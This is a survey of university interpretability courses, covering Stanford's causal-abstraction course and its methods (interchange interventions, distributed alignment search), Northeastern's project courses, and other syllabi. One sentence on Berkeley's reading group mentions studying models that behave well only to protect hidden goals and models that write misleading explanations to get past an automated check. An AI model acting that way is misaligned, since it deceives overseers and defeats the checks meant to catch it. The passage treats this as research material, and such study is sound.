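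The results carry over less well to transformers, which have many heads in many layers. Both 2019 papers drew their main conclusions from recurrent networks with one attention layer. A student who remembers only the title "Attention is not Explanation" might dismiss attention patterns altogether, even though those patterns gave Wang and colleagues a useful first clue about the name movers.

Students can also read criticism of a method alongside the method itself, without six weeks of history. In Tel Aviv, the optional reading for the week on neurons includes a paper on an interpretability illusion in BERT. The week on editing facts lists one on surprising differences between where a fact seems to be stored and where editing it works. Students can skip optional reading, but in Boston the critique of attention and the reply to it were both required for the same class.

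## Stanford's CS 221M: a course organised around causal methods

Stanford's CS 221M, first offered in spring 2026, spent most of its lectures on explanations that a researcher can check by changing a network's internal state, whereas the seminars at Boston, Maryland and Tel Aviv divided their time among many kinds of explanation. More than 200 people applied. The staff raised the class size but lacked the teachers, mentors and computing power to admit everyone.

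Thomas Icard, Amir Zur and Jing Huang of Stanford taught CS 221M with Atticus Geiger of Goodfire, an interpretability company. Goodfire had given three lectures in another Stanford course the previous autumn, according to its *Stanford Guest Lectures*. CS 221M had five weeks of lectures built around coding notebooks, four weeks of guest lectures and a last week for student presentations. The guests included Neel Nanda, David Bau and Naomi Saphra.

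Students began with a review of language models, then studied models' outward behaviour, input attribution and probes. From the third week, the lectures covered interventions: steering, the theory of causal abstraction, causal mediation analysis, the design of counterfactual inputs, and automated search. The course description lists sparse autoencoders, but they don't appear in any lecture title.

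### Why causal abstraction is at the centre

All four instructors co-wrote *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), the theory paper behind the course. It starts from the premise that researchers can already read every weight and activation in a network, but lack a shorter description in terms people understand and a way to tell whether that description is true of the network or merely plausible. Causal abstraction tests the description by checking whether it predicts what the network will do when someone interferes with it.

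Geiger and colleagues also argue that most of the field's methods fit this framework, including activation patching, path patching, circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and steering. Causal mediation analysis, for example, amounts to testing a simple algorithm with three variables in a chain, from the input through an intermediate variable to the output. A lecturer can therefore teach the general theory first and treat older methods as special cases. The Stanford course does this, covering mediation analysis two days after the theory.

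### Testing whether a network stores a + b

The standard introductory example comes from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021). A network takes three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and outputs their sum. One hypothesis is that it first adds *a* and *b*, stores the result, and then adds *c*.

To test this, the researcher writes the suspected algorithm as a high-level causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. Here the rules are $S = a + b$ and $\text{output} = S + c$. The researcher then proposes an alignment, which matches each variable to a place in the network. The causal model's inputs and output match the network's, so the researcher only has to guess a location $L$ for $S$, such as the activation at one layer and token position.

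An interchange intervention tests the guess by combining activation patching with the same swap in the algorithm:

1. Patch the activation at $L$ from a run on a source input, (4, 5, 6), into a run on a base input, (1, 2, 3).
2. Make the same swap in the algorithm. $S$ becomes 4 + 5 = 9, *c* is still 3, and the output is 12.
3. Check whether the network also outputs 12.

Without the intervention, the network would output 6 for the base and 15 for the source, so 12 is wrong for both. The researcher therefore has to predict a specific wrong answer, whereas success in the Eiffel Tower patching experiment meant reproducing the answer from the other prompt. The test also goes further than a probe, which might find *a* + *b* in a place that the network never uses.

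Geiger's slides for the course apply the same idea to carrying in two-digit addition. The ones digits produce a carry in 17 + 25 but not in 30 + 47. If a location stores the carry, copying its activation from the second problem to the first should change the answer from 42 to 32.

A single successful swap proves little, especially with the textbook pair. Each source number is exactly 3 larger than its base counterpart, so a network that stored the sum of any two of the numbers would output 12 after the swap. *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, a Stanford AI Lab blog post on the method, uses (1, 3, 5) as the base instead, so each of the three possible sums leads to a different output.

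| What $L$ stores | Output for base (1, 2, 3) | Output for base (1, 3, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 14 |
| *a* + *c* | 12 | 13 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 12 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 15 | 15 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 9 |

This is presumably why the course has a whole lecture on designing counterfactuals. The rival hypotheses are realistic. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) tests all three pairs, along with "nothing summed yet" and "everything summed", on a GPT-2 small trained to add three numbers.

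If $L$ holds *a* and *b* without adding them, swapping the whole activation still gives the output predicted for *a* + *b*, whatever numbers the researcher chooses. To rule out separate storage, the researcher has to look for a part of $L$ that carries *a* alone.

### Scoring a hypothesis

Interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree:

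$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,x') \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[N_{L \leftarrow x'}(x) = A_{S \leftarrow x'}(x)\big].$$

$D$ is a set of pairs, each with a base $x$ and a source $x'$. $N_{L \leftarrow x'}(x)$ is the network's output on the base after the swap, $A_{S \leftarrow x'}(x)$ is the algorithm's, and the bracket equals 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. With single digits there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million pairs. An IIA of 1 on all of them would mean that $L$ plays the role of $S$. A network can be perfectly accurate on the task and still have a low IIA if it solves the task some other way.

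Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small on a logic task in which the answer is true if $o_1$ and $o_2$ are both true, or if $o_3$ is true. The hypothesis that the network stores the answer at one particular location scored about 0.78. They then grouped inputs that could be swapped with each other in both directions without breaking the prediction. For most inputs in the well-explained group, $o_1$ and $o_2$ were not both true, so the answer depended only on $o_3$, and a feature that tracks only $o_3$ would be indistinguishable from one that tracks the full answer. A student who reported 0.78 as "mostly right" would miss that the hypothesis was right for one kind of input and wrong for another.

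### Distributed alignment search

So far the alignment has matched a variable to a whole activation or a group of neurons, which can fail if the network stores the variable as a direction. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposed distributed alignment search (DAS) to find such directions.

DAS rotates both activations into a new set of axes, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates the result back:

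$$h' = R^{\top}\big[(I - P)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + P\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big].$$

$R$ is the rotation and $R^{\top}$ undoes it. $P$ keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the others to zero, while $I - P$ does the opposite. The new activation $h'$ therefore combines the variable's value from the source with everything else from the base.

Their smallest example is a network that computes "*p* and *q*", with true coded as 1 and false as 0. It rotates the point (*p*, *q*) by 20 degrees to get two neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and answers true if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is positive. The hypothesis is that the network stores *p* separately. If so, copying the stored value of *p* from the source (true, true) into the base (false, true) should change the base's answer to true.

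| Run | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| Source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |
| Base with $h_1$ from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | False |
| Base with *p* swapped after rotation | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

Swapping the first neuron fails because each neuron holds a mixture of *p* and *q*. Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees gives (0, 1) for the base and (1, 1) for the source. Swapping the first coordinate now changes only *p*, and the network produces the predicted output.

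In a real network nobody knows the angle, so DAS learns it. The researcher freezes the network, picks a layer and the number of coordinates to swap, and generates many pairs of inputs. The algorithm supplies the correct output after each swap, and gradient descent adjusts $R$ until the network's output matches it. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a later version in the course readings that also learns how many coordinates to swap.

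Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and returns true if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. They hypothesised that the network first computes whether each pair matches. DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer, whereas a search over groups of neurons reached at most 0.60 (chance is 0.50). A rival hypothesis, that the network stores the identity of the first object for later use, scored near chance.

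They also obtained a perfect score on BERT for a variable recording whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But the subspace they had found split almost perfectly into two parts, each encoding the identity of one word. BERT was storing the two words without yet computing the relation between them, much as a network might store *a* and *b* without adding them. Students who stopped at the perfect score would have wrongly concluded that BERT had already computed entailment.

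### Can a flexible alignment fit anything?

Because DAS trains the rotation to pass the test, a high score could be due as much to that training as to the network itself. Geiger and colleagues checked this on untrained networks with random weights. DAS could not raise the IIA of small networks, but it could raise the IIA of networks whose hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input.

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if researchers allow any reversible map, any algorithm counts as an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The proof's main assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for any given output, each layer has some activation that can produce it.

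The rough reason is that if every input produces a distinct activation, a sufficiently complicated map can relabel the activations so that one coordinate holds whatever variable the algorithm needs. A swap then creates a combination of coordinates that may match no real input, but the map can convert it back into an activation that produces the required output. The map therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network may never have computed the variable.

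The experiments show that part of this happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network and tested language models of 31 to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. The hypothesised algorithm stores only whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible enough map, even randomly initialised models reached 100 per cent IIA, although they couldn't do the task. On the equality task, the variables are much harder to find with a rotation in the third layer than in the first. This difference disappeared with the flexible map, so the results no longer indicated where in the network the computation happens.

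#### Keeping to linear maps

The simplest reply is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's score rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, as a useful measure should. A rotation can also fail outright. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in four-digit problems, and the best interventions scored 1.6 and 12.5 per cent on held-out pairs for two versions of a model.

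The restriction to linear maps is justified only to the extent that networks store variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some do not, and they advise using linear maps only where there is reason to expect linear storage. Otherwise, researchers have to trade the map's accuracy against its complexity, and no one has a principled rule for doing so, a problem the older literature on probes also left unsolved. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, answered that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model, though they accepted that smaller networks have them.

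*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) weakens this reply. It describes a language model with a direction that records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman, and an unrelated direction that determines whether the next verb is "is" or "are". The model never uses gender to choose the verb, but a linear map can join the two directions.

In an example with invented numbers, the first coordinate is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", and the model writes "are" whenever the second coordinate is positive. The second coordinate is −0.5 for both, so the model correctly writes "is" after each. We then swap along the diagonal between the two axes, with "the man" as the base and "the woman" as the source. Their first coordinates differ by 2, and the swap adds half of that to each coordinate of the base, moving it from (−1, −0.5) to (0, 0.5). The verb becomes "are",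 as if gender controlled it. Sutter and colleagues found such features in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations.

#### Asking for predictions

In their second reply, Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and grant that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can fit to it. Hilary Putnam and other philosophers had raised a similar problem about physical systems decades earlier. But Geiger and colleagues argue that most of these algorithms explain nothing worth knowing, because people want explanations that predict what a system will do in new cases. A child who really compares pairs for sameness should still cope when arrows replace the faces she practised on. An algorithm forced onto a network through a contrived map doesn't support such predictions. They cite work by Jing Huang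 and others in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models behave on altered versions of a task.

The objectors' own results support this. When Sutter and colleagues trained their flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, the IIA was low. But they had also measured their 100 per cent scores on held-out examples, so an ordinary held-out set is not enough. The new inputs have to differ in a way that shouldn't matter if the hypothesis is true.

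Prediction also exposes the parasite in the verb example, since the unmodified model never writes "the woman are". It would help less against a parasite whose algorithm gives the right answers, because the false and true explanations would then predict the same ordinary behaviour. The demand for prediction still seems the stronger of the two replies, but it requires more than a high IIA, and a student who has only learned to run DAS won't have met it. Geiger's slides list the 2025 objection among the further reading.

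### One figure, explained

The final project makes up 75 per cent of the grade, and participation the rest. Stanford's *CS 221M Mechanistic Interpretability Syllabus* asks students, preferably in groups of two or three, to choose a published paper and reimplement one of its key figures. They present their work either as a notebook that mixes code with explanation or as a code repository with a one-page report. Each group has a mentor, a PhD or industry researcher in the field. The staff check whether the group replicated the figure and whether another student on the course could get the gist of the paper from the code and explanation.

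The syllabus says that replicating a whole paper is not the goal, since most interpretability papers already come with public code. Because that code is available, a finished figure is weak evidence of skill, and the explanation matters a great deal. For DAS, for instance, a group would have to explain why the source inputs differ from the base inputs as they do and what a score of 0.5 would mean. The assignment suits a ten-week course for students new to the field because they know someone has already achieved the result, and a mentor can quickly tell whether they are on track.

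In original research, students would benefit from choosing a good question and knowing when to give up. They don't have to make either decision when they reproduce a published figure or do ARENA's exercises. A group that carefully showed that a figure doesn't reproduce would have a more valuable result than a copy of the figure, but would get no obvious credit under the stated criterion for completion. The criterion also doesn't require the kind of check relevant to the dispute over alignments, such as running the same analysis on an untrained model or on names that weren't used to train the map.

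## Northeastern's two courses: research teams and practical usefulness

In spring 2026, students in David Bau's Neural Mechanics course at Northeastern University had to find an open question and write a paper on it by the end of term, whereas students in CS 221M reproduce a published figure. That same term, Byron Wallace, who co-wrote *Attention is not Explanation*, also taught a Northeastern seminar called Actionable Interpretability. His students asked whether the field's methods help people who build or rely on AI models.

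### Neural Mechanics: one concept per team

Each team had about three members: a doctoral student from outside computer science, a graduate student in computer science or machine learning, and a mentor from Bau's lab. The team chose a concept from the first student's field and studied how language models encode it. Northeastern University's *Week 0* lists burden of proof, conservation laws and harmonic relationships in music among its suggestions. The teams mix disciplines because the highest-stakes uses of language models are in fields such as medicine and law, while interpretability researchers mostly study questions that matter to other machine-learning researchers. A legal scholar is more likely than an interpretability researcher to know which legal concept is worth studying for a term.

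On 15 January each team pitched its idea in five minutes. The class discussed each idea using five criteria for a good question from clinical research: feasible, interesting, novel, ethical and relevant. To be feasible, a project needed a model that handles the concept and whose internals the team could inspect. A careful negative result also counted as success.

After that, the class learned a method each Tuesday, and each Thursday the teams presented findings from their own projects. The lecturers also put students' submitted questions about the readings on the slides, beside the relevant material. The table follows the schedule from Northeastern University (2026).

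| Week | Tuesday | Work on the project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logit lens | Pitch |
| 2 | Steering | First plots |
| 3 | Evaluation | Benchmark and choice of model |
| 4 | Geometry of representations | Interactive visualisations |
| 5 | Activation patching | Causal experiments; start of the paper file |
| 6 | Probes | Trained probe |
| 7 | Input attribution | Draft introduction |
| 8 | Circuits | Circuit analysis; repeated experiments |
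| 9 | Training dynamics and human understanding | Tests at other scales or on more varied data |
| 10 | Workshop and feedback | Final experiments |
| 11 | How to write a paper | Introduction and methods for peer review |
| 12 | Guest lectures | Complete draft and five-minute talk |
| 13 | Discussion of results | Editing |
| 14 | Final presentations | Finished paper |

In Northeastern University's *Prologue*, Bau explains that he put exploratory tools first so that teams could begin research while still learning. Circuits come later because they take more preparation. The drawback is that teams make their first striking plots before they have learned most of the controls. For example, a team steers a model in week 2 but doesn't study control tasks for probes until week 6.

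### Running a large model from a laptop

Many of the models worth studying are too big for a student's computer. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, and one with 405 billion takes up 810. Students can pay a company to run such a model, but they usually get back only text and perhaps some probabilities, not the activations they would need for probing or patching.

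Northeastern's answer is to run experiments where the model is hosted. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) describes two tools for this. The nnsight library extends PyTorch so that a researcher can write an experiment on one computer and run it on another. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a service that keeps large models loaded and runs these experiments for many users. Bau and Wallace co-authored the paper.

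A student's request goes through these steps:

1. The student opens an online notebook and enters two keys, one for NDIF and one for Hugging Face, the platform that distributes the models.
2. The student writes Python code as though the model were in the notebook. The code might run a prompt, replace the residual stream at layer 15 with a stored activation, and save the resulting logits.
3. The nnsight library doesn't run the model yet. It simulates the model's steps without any data and records where the student's operations fall among them. The result is an intervention graph.
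4. The notebook sends the graph to NDIF, which schedules the request and routes it to a model that is already loaded. NDIF spreads the weights of a very large model over several GPUs.
5. NDIF runs the prompt and carries out the student's operations at the recorded points.
6. The notebook receives the values that the student chose to save.

Students in the first class didn't have to write any code. In *Neural Mechanics Week 1*, Bau (2026) had them open a browser workbench connected to NDIF, select Llama 3.1-8b and type "Miles Davis plays the". The workbench applied the logit lens at every layer and position and displayed the results as a heat map. At the last position, the top token was "Miles" from layer 23 to 29, "horn" at layer 30 and "trumpet" at layer 31. The course's tutorial shows a smoother progression for the same sentence, so students saw in the first week that real output can be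 messier than the diagram.

They then tried to reproduce a result by Wendler and colleagues, in which a model translating from French to Chinese seems to pass through English. In Bau's example, the Chinese word for "flower" ranked first at layer 28, but English returned at layer 29. One explanation is that the model represents the concept of a flower in a way that doesn't depend on language. Another is that the unembedding matrix favours English tokens, so almost any intermediate state would look English through the logit lens. In the tutorial, students have to design an experiment that could distinguish these explanations, although they won't learn activation patching for another four weeks.

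### One project: do language models get puns?

Neural Mechanics uses a worked example, *Do LLMs Know What a Pun Is?*, through most of the term. It investigates whether models represent the double meaning of a pun, and whether that representation does anything besides help them complete jokes. The pitch compares puns to superposition because one word carries two meanings. The comparison is loose, but puns are practical to study because a pun can depend on a single word, so the researcher knows at which position to look for the model's choice.

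#### The benchmark

Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT helped expand a small set of fill-in-the-blank jokes to about 1,000. The models then rated every joke from 0 to 10. Claude rewrote those averaging below 7, and the researchers hand-edited the jokes that were kept, leaving 205. Each has a literal ending and a pun. For instance, "The crab never shared his toys because he was" can end with "greedy" or "shellfish".

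Five Llama models completed each joke 21 times. The smallest, with 3 billion parameters, produced a pun 16 per cent of the time, and the largest, with 405 billion, did so 41 per cent of the time. These averages combine very different jokes. All the models completed 24 of the jokes with the pun, but the pun was nearly the only word that made sense there, as when an arctic navigator knows how to break the "ice". Completing such jokes correctly may not require a sense of humour. On another 88 jokes, the models almost never produced the pun. For example, every model wrote that a tailor won his court case because of an excellent "lawyer", not an excellent "suit".

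*Experiments* describes a test of whether context could change this. The researchers took 50 of the 88 jokes and put two sentences before each. In one version these sentences had literal endings, and in the other they ended in puns, such as "The dieter went to the paint store to get thinner."

| Model | Puns after literal sentences | Puns after puns | Net gain, out of 50 jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
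| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 2% | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 10% | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14% | 52% | 19 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14% | 50% | 18 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 22% | 64% | 21 |

The researchers conclude that a "sharp phase transition" occurs between 8 and 70 billion parameters, where the effect becomes 19 times as large. The larger models clearly respond to the context. But the 8-billion-parameter model made only one pun, and a second would have halved the 19-fold increase. The researchers also tested no models between those sizes, so a gradual rise would fit the data equally well.

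Even the large effect doesn't show that a model represents both meanings of "battery" when an iPhone is "arrested and charged with" it. The earlier puns may simply prompt the model to continue the same kind of text. A team has to examine the model's internals to find out more.

#### Looking for a pun direction

In Northeastern University's *Week 4*, students run 20 to 30 puns and as many ordinary sentences through a model and save the residual stream at the final token. They plot the activations in two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most, and compare an early, a middle and a late layer. Then they compute the difference between the average activations for puns and for ordinary sentences, as in Nanda's happiness exercise, and test the resulting "pun direction" on sentences they didn't use to compute it.

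The result depends on how well the two sets match. Northeastern University's *Week 3* recommends minimal pairs, which differ only in the concept under study, and gives the example of "Could you please pass the salt?" and "Pass the salt." It lists length among the things that stay the same, although the first sentence has six words and the second has three. A politeness direction computed from such pairs would probably partly reflect length.

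#### Causal tests and probes

The causal exercise in week 5 has the same difficulty. Students add noise to the token vectors of a pun, then restore the original activations one layer and position at a time to see where the model's response to the pun returns. They also patch activations from a pun into a sentence that isn't a pun. Northeastern University's *Week 5* suggests pairing "Time flies like an arrow; fruit flies like a banana" with "Time passes like an arrow; fruit falls like a stone". Three words change, so a successful patch might move information about bananas or flying rather than humour.

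A pair of prompts from week 3 works better. Each contains a sentence about a former banker who lost either "interest" or "patience", followed by a question about whether the sentence is a pun. The prompts differ by only one word, and the model answers several tokens later, so a team can patch the positions between that word and the answer and see whether the answer changes.

In week 6, students train probes and compare the results with those from patching. According to Northeastern University's *Tutorial*, if patching a layer has a strong effect but a linear probe finds nothing there, the model may use the information in a form the probe can't detect.

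Bau and his colleagues trained an eight-layer network on sequences of moves from the board game Othello, and it learned to make legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time. They then tested whether it kept track of the board. According to the slides for Neural Mechanics' *Probing* (2026), linear probes did badly at telling whether a square was black, white or empty, so the researchers used more flexible ones. Nanda later showed that linear probes work if the labels distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's. The network had stored the board in a simple form, but the researchers had chosen the wrong categories. A team studying burden of proof could easily make the same mistake, because its labels come from legal scholarship and the model may divide the subject differently.

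#### From a circuit to a paper

By week 8, a team has several clues about which layers and positions matter. The students turn these into a hypothesis and then search for a circuit automatically. An older algorithm, ACDC, patches one connection at a time. It takes about ten minutes on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small and would be far too slow for a very large model. Edge attribution patching needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate the effect of every connection, using the difference between the two runs and the gradient. But a connection can look unimportant if the gradient is close to zero, so the students use a version with integrated gradients, which avoids this problem.

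They take the five highest-scoring attention heads, patch them from a pun into an ordinary sentence, and then disable them to see how much of the effect disappears.

Overlap with a trusted circuit can be a misleading way to judge a new one. The slides for Neural Mechanics' *Neural Circuits in Language Models* give the example of a known circuit with ten connections, five critical and five less so. A new circuit that contains only the less critical five overlaps with half of the original but reproduces almost none of the behaviour. Even a circuit that does reproduce the behaviour is only a list of parts, so students still have to work out what each part does and test that account with suitable counterfactuals.

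The pun project has published results only for the benchmark and the priming test. Neural Mechanics lists the search for a layer, a direction and a causal effect as next steps. Students can therefore see how to begin a project on a new concept, but the example has no finished circuit to compare with their own.

Teams draft an introduction in week 7, before they have looked for a circuit. Writing this early can help them see which experiment is missing. It can also commit them to an explanation that later results don't support, so the week 8 instruction to refine hypotheses and repeat experiments matters more. Other students reviewed the introductions and methods on 2 April, and the finished papers were due on 22 April.

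### Actionable Interpretability: is any of this useful?

*Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) uses interpretability methods to expand a model's vocabulary. It describes actionable interpretability as work that develops and uses such methods "for a clear downstream purpose". Steering a model and detecting harmful behaviour both count. Under this definition, a team could write an excellent paper on how a model represents conservation laws, but the work would not be actionable if it had no such purpose.

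In Wallace's seminar, students took one of three roles for the sessions assigned to them. The discussion lead summarised the papers, Reviewer 1 presented their strengths and Reviewer 2 criticised them. Everyone also had to post a question on each reading before class. A group project made up 50 per cent of the grade, presentations and critiques 40 per cent and participation 10 per cent.

A designated defender helps keep a class of graduate students from only listing a paper's faults. But neither reviewer had to decide whether the strengths outweighed the weaknesses, which was left to the discussion. In Jia's course, the "concluder" had to make that judgement when papers disagreed.

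The first half of the term covered methods, from probing and patching to circuits and written descriptions of activations. Wallace often assigned a method together with a reason to doubt it. Students read about sparse autoencoders alongside evidence that the autoencoders also appear to find interpretable features in untrained transformers, and one session on "complications" was entirely about interpretability illusions. A class in mid-February was about where the field should go next.

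### Do explanations help people?

The class then turned to experiments with human subjects. Northeastern's readings for 16 March included *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, in which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants in total. They asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression, which multiplies each feature, such as floor area, by a weight and adds up the results.

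The researchers varied whether the model used two features or eight, and whether participants saw its weights or only its predictions. The two-feature and eight-feature models made practically identical predictions. For each apartment, participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw the prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow those predictions more closely. Participants who saw the weights were also worse at noticing when the model was badly wrong, such as when it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

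The weights of a linear regression completely describe how it reaches its answer, so unfaithful explanations can't account for this result. The result counts against the assumption that a faithful explanation will help people catch mistakes. But the participants were recruited online, weren't professional valuers, and were judging apartment prices. A doctor checking a language model's diagnosis might use an explanation quite differently.

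The other assigned studies help show when explanations are useful to people. Lai and Tan asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Explanations alone improved their accuracy slightly, while showing the model's answer improved it by more than 20 per cent in relative terms, so most of the benefit came from seeing the answer.

Wallace assigned a more encouraging paper by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who ran five studies with 731 participants. People had to find the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations made them less likely to accept a wrong answer when checking the answer with the explanation was much easier than solving the maze unaided. This may be why the weights didn't help with the apartments. Someone who knows the weight for bathrooms still has to notice that three bathrooms are odd for a one-bedroom home.

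Buçinca and colleagues found that how well people predicted an AI's decisions did not indicate how well they would make decisions with its help. In the apartment study, likewise, the people best at simulating the model were no better at catching its errors. A researcher who tests an explanation only by asking people to predict the model could therefore wrongly conclude that the explanation is useful.

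None of these experiments tested a circuit, a probe or a sparse autoencoder, so they don't show that such methods would fail, but they are a good reason to test the methods with their intended users. A guest session on 18 March, in which Hiba Ahsan discussed healthcare, came closer to the methods from the first half of the term. One of the readings was a study of racial bias that she co-wrote. The researchers found a sparse autoencoder feature that was active on phrases such as "African American" but also on "incarceration". Steering with it reduced bias in simple settings but did much less in realistic clinical tasks, so the feature was more useful for finding bias than for reducing it.

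Wallace's students had about six weeks for their projects, from proposals on 9 and 11 March to reports on 22 April, compared with 14 weeks for the teams in Neural Mechanics. He cancelled a class on 30 March so that students could work on their projects or on papers for COLM, a conference on language modelling. Neither course's page lists any resulting papers. Another of Bau's classes put its projects in an online handbook, *The Structure and Interpretation of Deep Networks*, including work on jailbreaks and on making a model forget personal information.

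## What a standard syllabus contains and where its parts came from

The three Stanford and Northeastern courses set very different work, but all covered probes, steering and causal interventions. Courses with less time or quite different aims cover much of the same material.

### A reading group, a seminar and two project courses

Graduate students in UC Berkeley's reading group spent four weeks on what interpretability is for, including one on neuroscience, then nine on methods and two on the limits of interpretability. In the last two weeks, they read about models that behave well only to protect hidden goals and models that write misleading explanations to get past an automated check.

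Saarland University's *Software Project* (2025) covers six methods, each with a short lecture, a practical part and homework. From January to March, students do a small project of their own. The instructor warns that the course takes about as much work as a bachelor's thesis, but says some earlier students published their results.

The University of Utah has a weekly one-hour seminar that anyone may attend without enrolling. Enrolled students earn their grade by participating. Participants should already understand transformers and the stages of language-model training well, and be ready for mathematical detail. In a separate course there, Marasović (2026) included early work on circuits among her planned topics.

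Carcassi's course in Amsterdam requires only some Python, because students apply existing libraries instead of learning the techniques in detail. Each group uses a different method on the same small model, which has learned a simple environment such as a maze. The groups then compare their findings to see whether a sparse autoencoder and a patching experiment lead to the same account of the model.

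### Eight syllabi compared

In the table, "yes" means the topic appears in the course's schedule, and "part" means it appears only in the course description or a reading. The table omits Utah's seminar, whose description covers format and prerequisites.

| Topic | Stanford | Northeastern, Neural Mechanics | Northeastern, Actionable | Boston | Maryland | Tel Aviv | Berkeley | Saarland project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
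| Probing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes |
| Logit lens | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | Part | – | Yes |
| Patching or causal mediation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes |
| Steering | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | – |
| Sparse autoencoders | Part | Part | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Circuits | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Editing facts or weights | – | Part | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Part | – |
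| Training dynamics | – | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Written reasoning | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Safety | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Usefulness to people | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |

Five topics make up the shared core of the eight courses. Probing, patching and sparse autoencoders appear in all eight in some form, and circuits and steering each appear in seven. Stanford's lectures on causal abstraction address a problem closely related to circuits, though no session has that title. Brown University's course description also names probing and causal interventions.

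Only three schedules list the logit lens, fewer than one might expect for such a simple method. A course marked with a dash may still cover the method, though. Stanford and Maryland publish lists of topics with few or no papers, so a student at either could have encountered the logit lens in a class on something else.

Outside the core, the choice of topics depends more on what an instructor thinks the methods are for. Only three of the eight schedules, for example, name safety as a topic, though many of the people who built the field hoped to reduce risks from advanced AI. Boston and Maryland each give it one class near the end of term, and Berkeley's group, which belongs to a wider programme on AI risk, gives it three weeks.

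### The usual order

Most instructors teach students to read a model's internal states first, then to patch them, and then to search for circuits. At the University of Maryland, probing came on 23 September, patching two days later and circuits on 23 October. This order is practical because a student can train a probe on saved activations, whereas finding a circuit takes many interventions and some judgement about which ones to run. But students don't strictly need probes to study circuits, and Saarland's project course teaches probing the week after circuit discovery.

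Sparse autoencoders come before circuits at Maryland, at Tel Aviv and in Wallace's seminar, and after them at Boston, Berkeley and Saarland. Either order can work, because students need to know about autoencoders first if the circuit's parts are features, but not if they are attention heads.

The placement of steering varies even more, probably because instructors use it for different purposes. Stanford taught it as one kind of intervention, two days after introducing causal methods. Maryland placed it among applications, near the end of term. *Transformer Architecture LLMs and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which has a biology course number, covers steering and model editing in week 14 of 15. Students who learn steering early are more likely to think of it as a way to test a hypothesis about a direction, while those who learn it late are more likely to think of it as a way to control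 a model.

### The one paper on every full reading list

Courses that share topics often share few readings. The Boston and Berkeley courses have only one required paper in common. That paper is also the only one on all five full reading lists, which come from Boston, Tel Aviv, Berkeley and Northeastern's two courses.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, by Meng, Bau and colleagues, introduced causal tracing, a method for finding the states that matter when a model recalls a fact. It also introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes the fact the model recalls by altering its weights. Researchers often call the whole paper ROME.

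Instructors use it for different lessons. Neural Mechanics students read it in the week on locating computations, and Wallace's students read it in a class on editing weights. The 2025 schedule for lacoco-lab's Saarland seminar, *Interpreting and Analyzing Neural Language Models*, required only the first two sections, which cover the tracing but not the editing.

#### Causal tracing

The experiment is a form of activation patching that uses noise in place of a second prompt:

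1. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model "The Space Needle is in downtown", for which the right answer is "Seattle", and saves every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the prompt is the same, but the researcher adds random noise to the token vectors of "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which landmark the sentence is about and will probably give a wrong answer.
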